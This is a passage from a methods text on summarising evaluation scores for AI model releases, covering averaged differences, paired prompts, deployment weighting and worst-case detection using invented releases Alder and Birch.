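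Separate scores can also hide a change that affects all of them. Suppose a new release is 0.3 points less cautious in each of 20 contexts, and each measured difference has a standard error of 0.25. Most of the 20 differences would probably not be significant, so a reader who checked them one by one might conclude that little had changed. The average difference has a standard error of 0.25/√20, or about 0.06, so the same drop is more than five standard errors from zero. Researchers who publish separate scores should therefore publish the average as well.

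### Matching the summary to its use

The right summary depends on the decision it will inform. In the table, Alder and Birch are two releases from one developer, and their scores are the invented ones from the start of this section.

| Use | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing releases | Difference on the same prompts, overall and per context | Alder leads by 2 overall, by 4 in coding and by 0 in fiction |
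| Predicting a deployment | Scores weighted by expected use | Alder 8.6, Birch 5.0 for an Assistant with 90% coding and 10% fiction |
| Finding the worst case | A score for every combination of persona and context | 3 for both |

To compare two releases, researchers should give both the same prompts and analyse the difference on each prompt, as Zhang, Lyu and colleagues do for accuracy. Suppose each release's scores have a variance of 4 across prompts, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. With separate prompts, the difference between two scores has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. With shared prompts, the variance is 8 − 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6, so a fifth as many prompts per release give the same precision. The average describes the difference well if it is similar in every context, but otherwise the developer also needs a profile for each context.

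Predicting a model's average profile in a deployment requires weighting each context by its share of the conversations there. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test's coding prompts as in the customer's, and that only the proportions differ. Real coding requests may be longer and include a company's own instructions, so a sample of the customer's conversations is a useful check. NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions they represent. Customers care about performance on the wider population, but estimates of it are less certain because the choice of questions adds error.

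Someone looking for the worst case should not average over the people or situations that matter. Dao-Sy and colleagues describe a panel in which three age groups mildly favour an option and one strongly opposes it. The average is mildly favourable, although one group would reject the result. In the invented data, Alder is 2 points more cautious than Birch on average, but its lowest score is no better than Birch's.

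Partial pooling is risky here because it pulls the scores of extreme contexts towards the average. Unpooled scores can exaggerate the extremes, since the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low. If 20 contexts have the same true score and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 1.9 points too low on average. A team can use the unpooled scores to pick a few suspicious contexts, then collect new answers there and estimate their scores from the new answers only. The team will find only the worst of the combinations it tested, so it should include rare contexts in the test.
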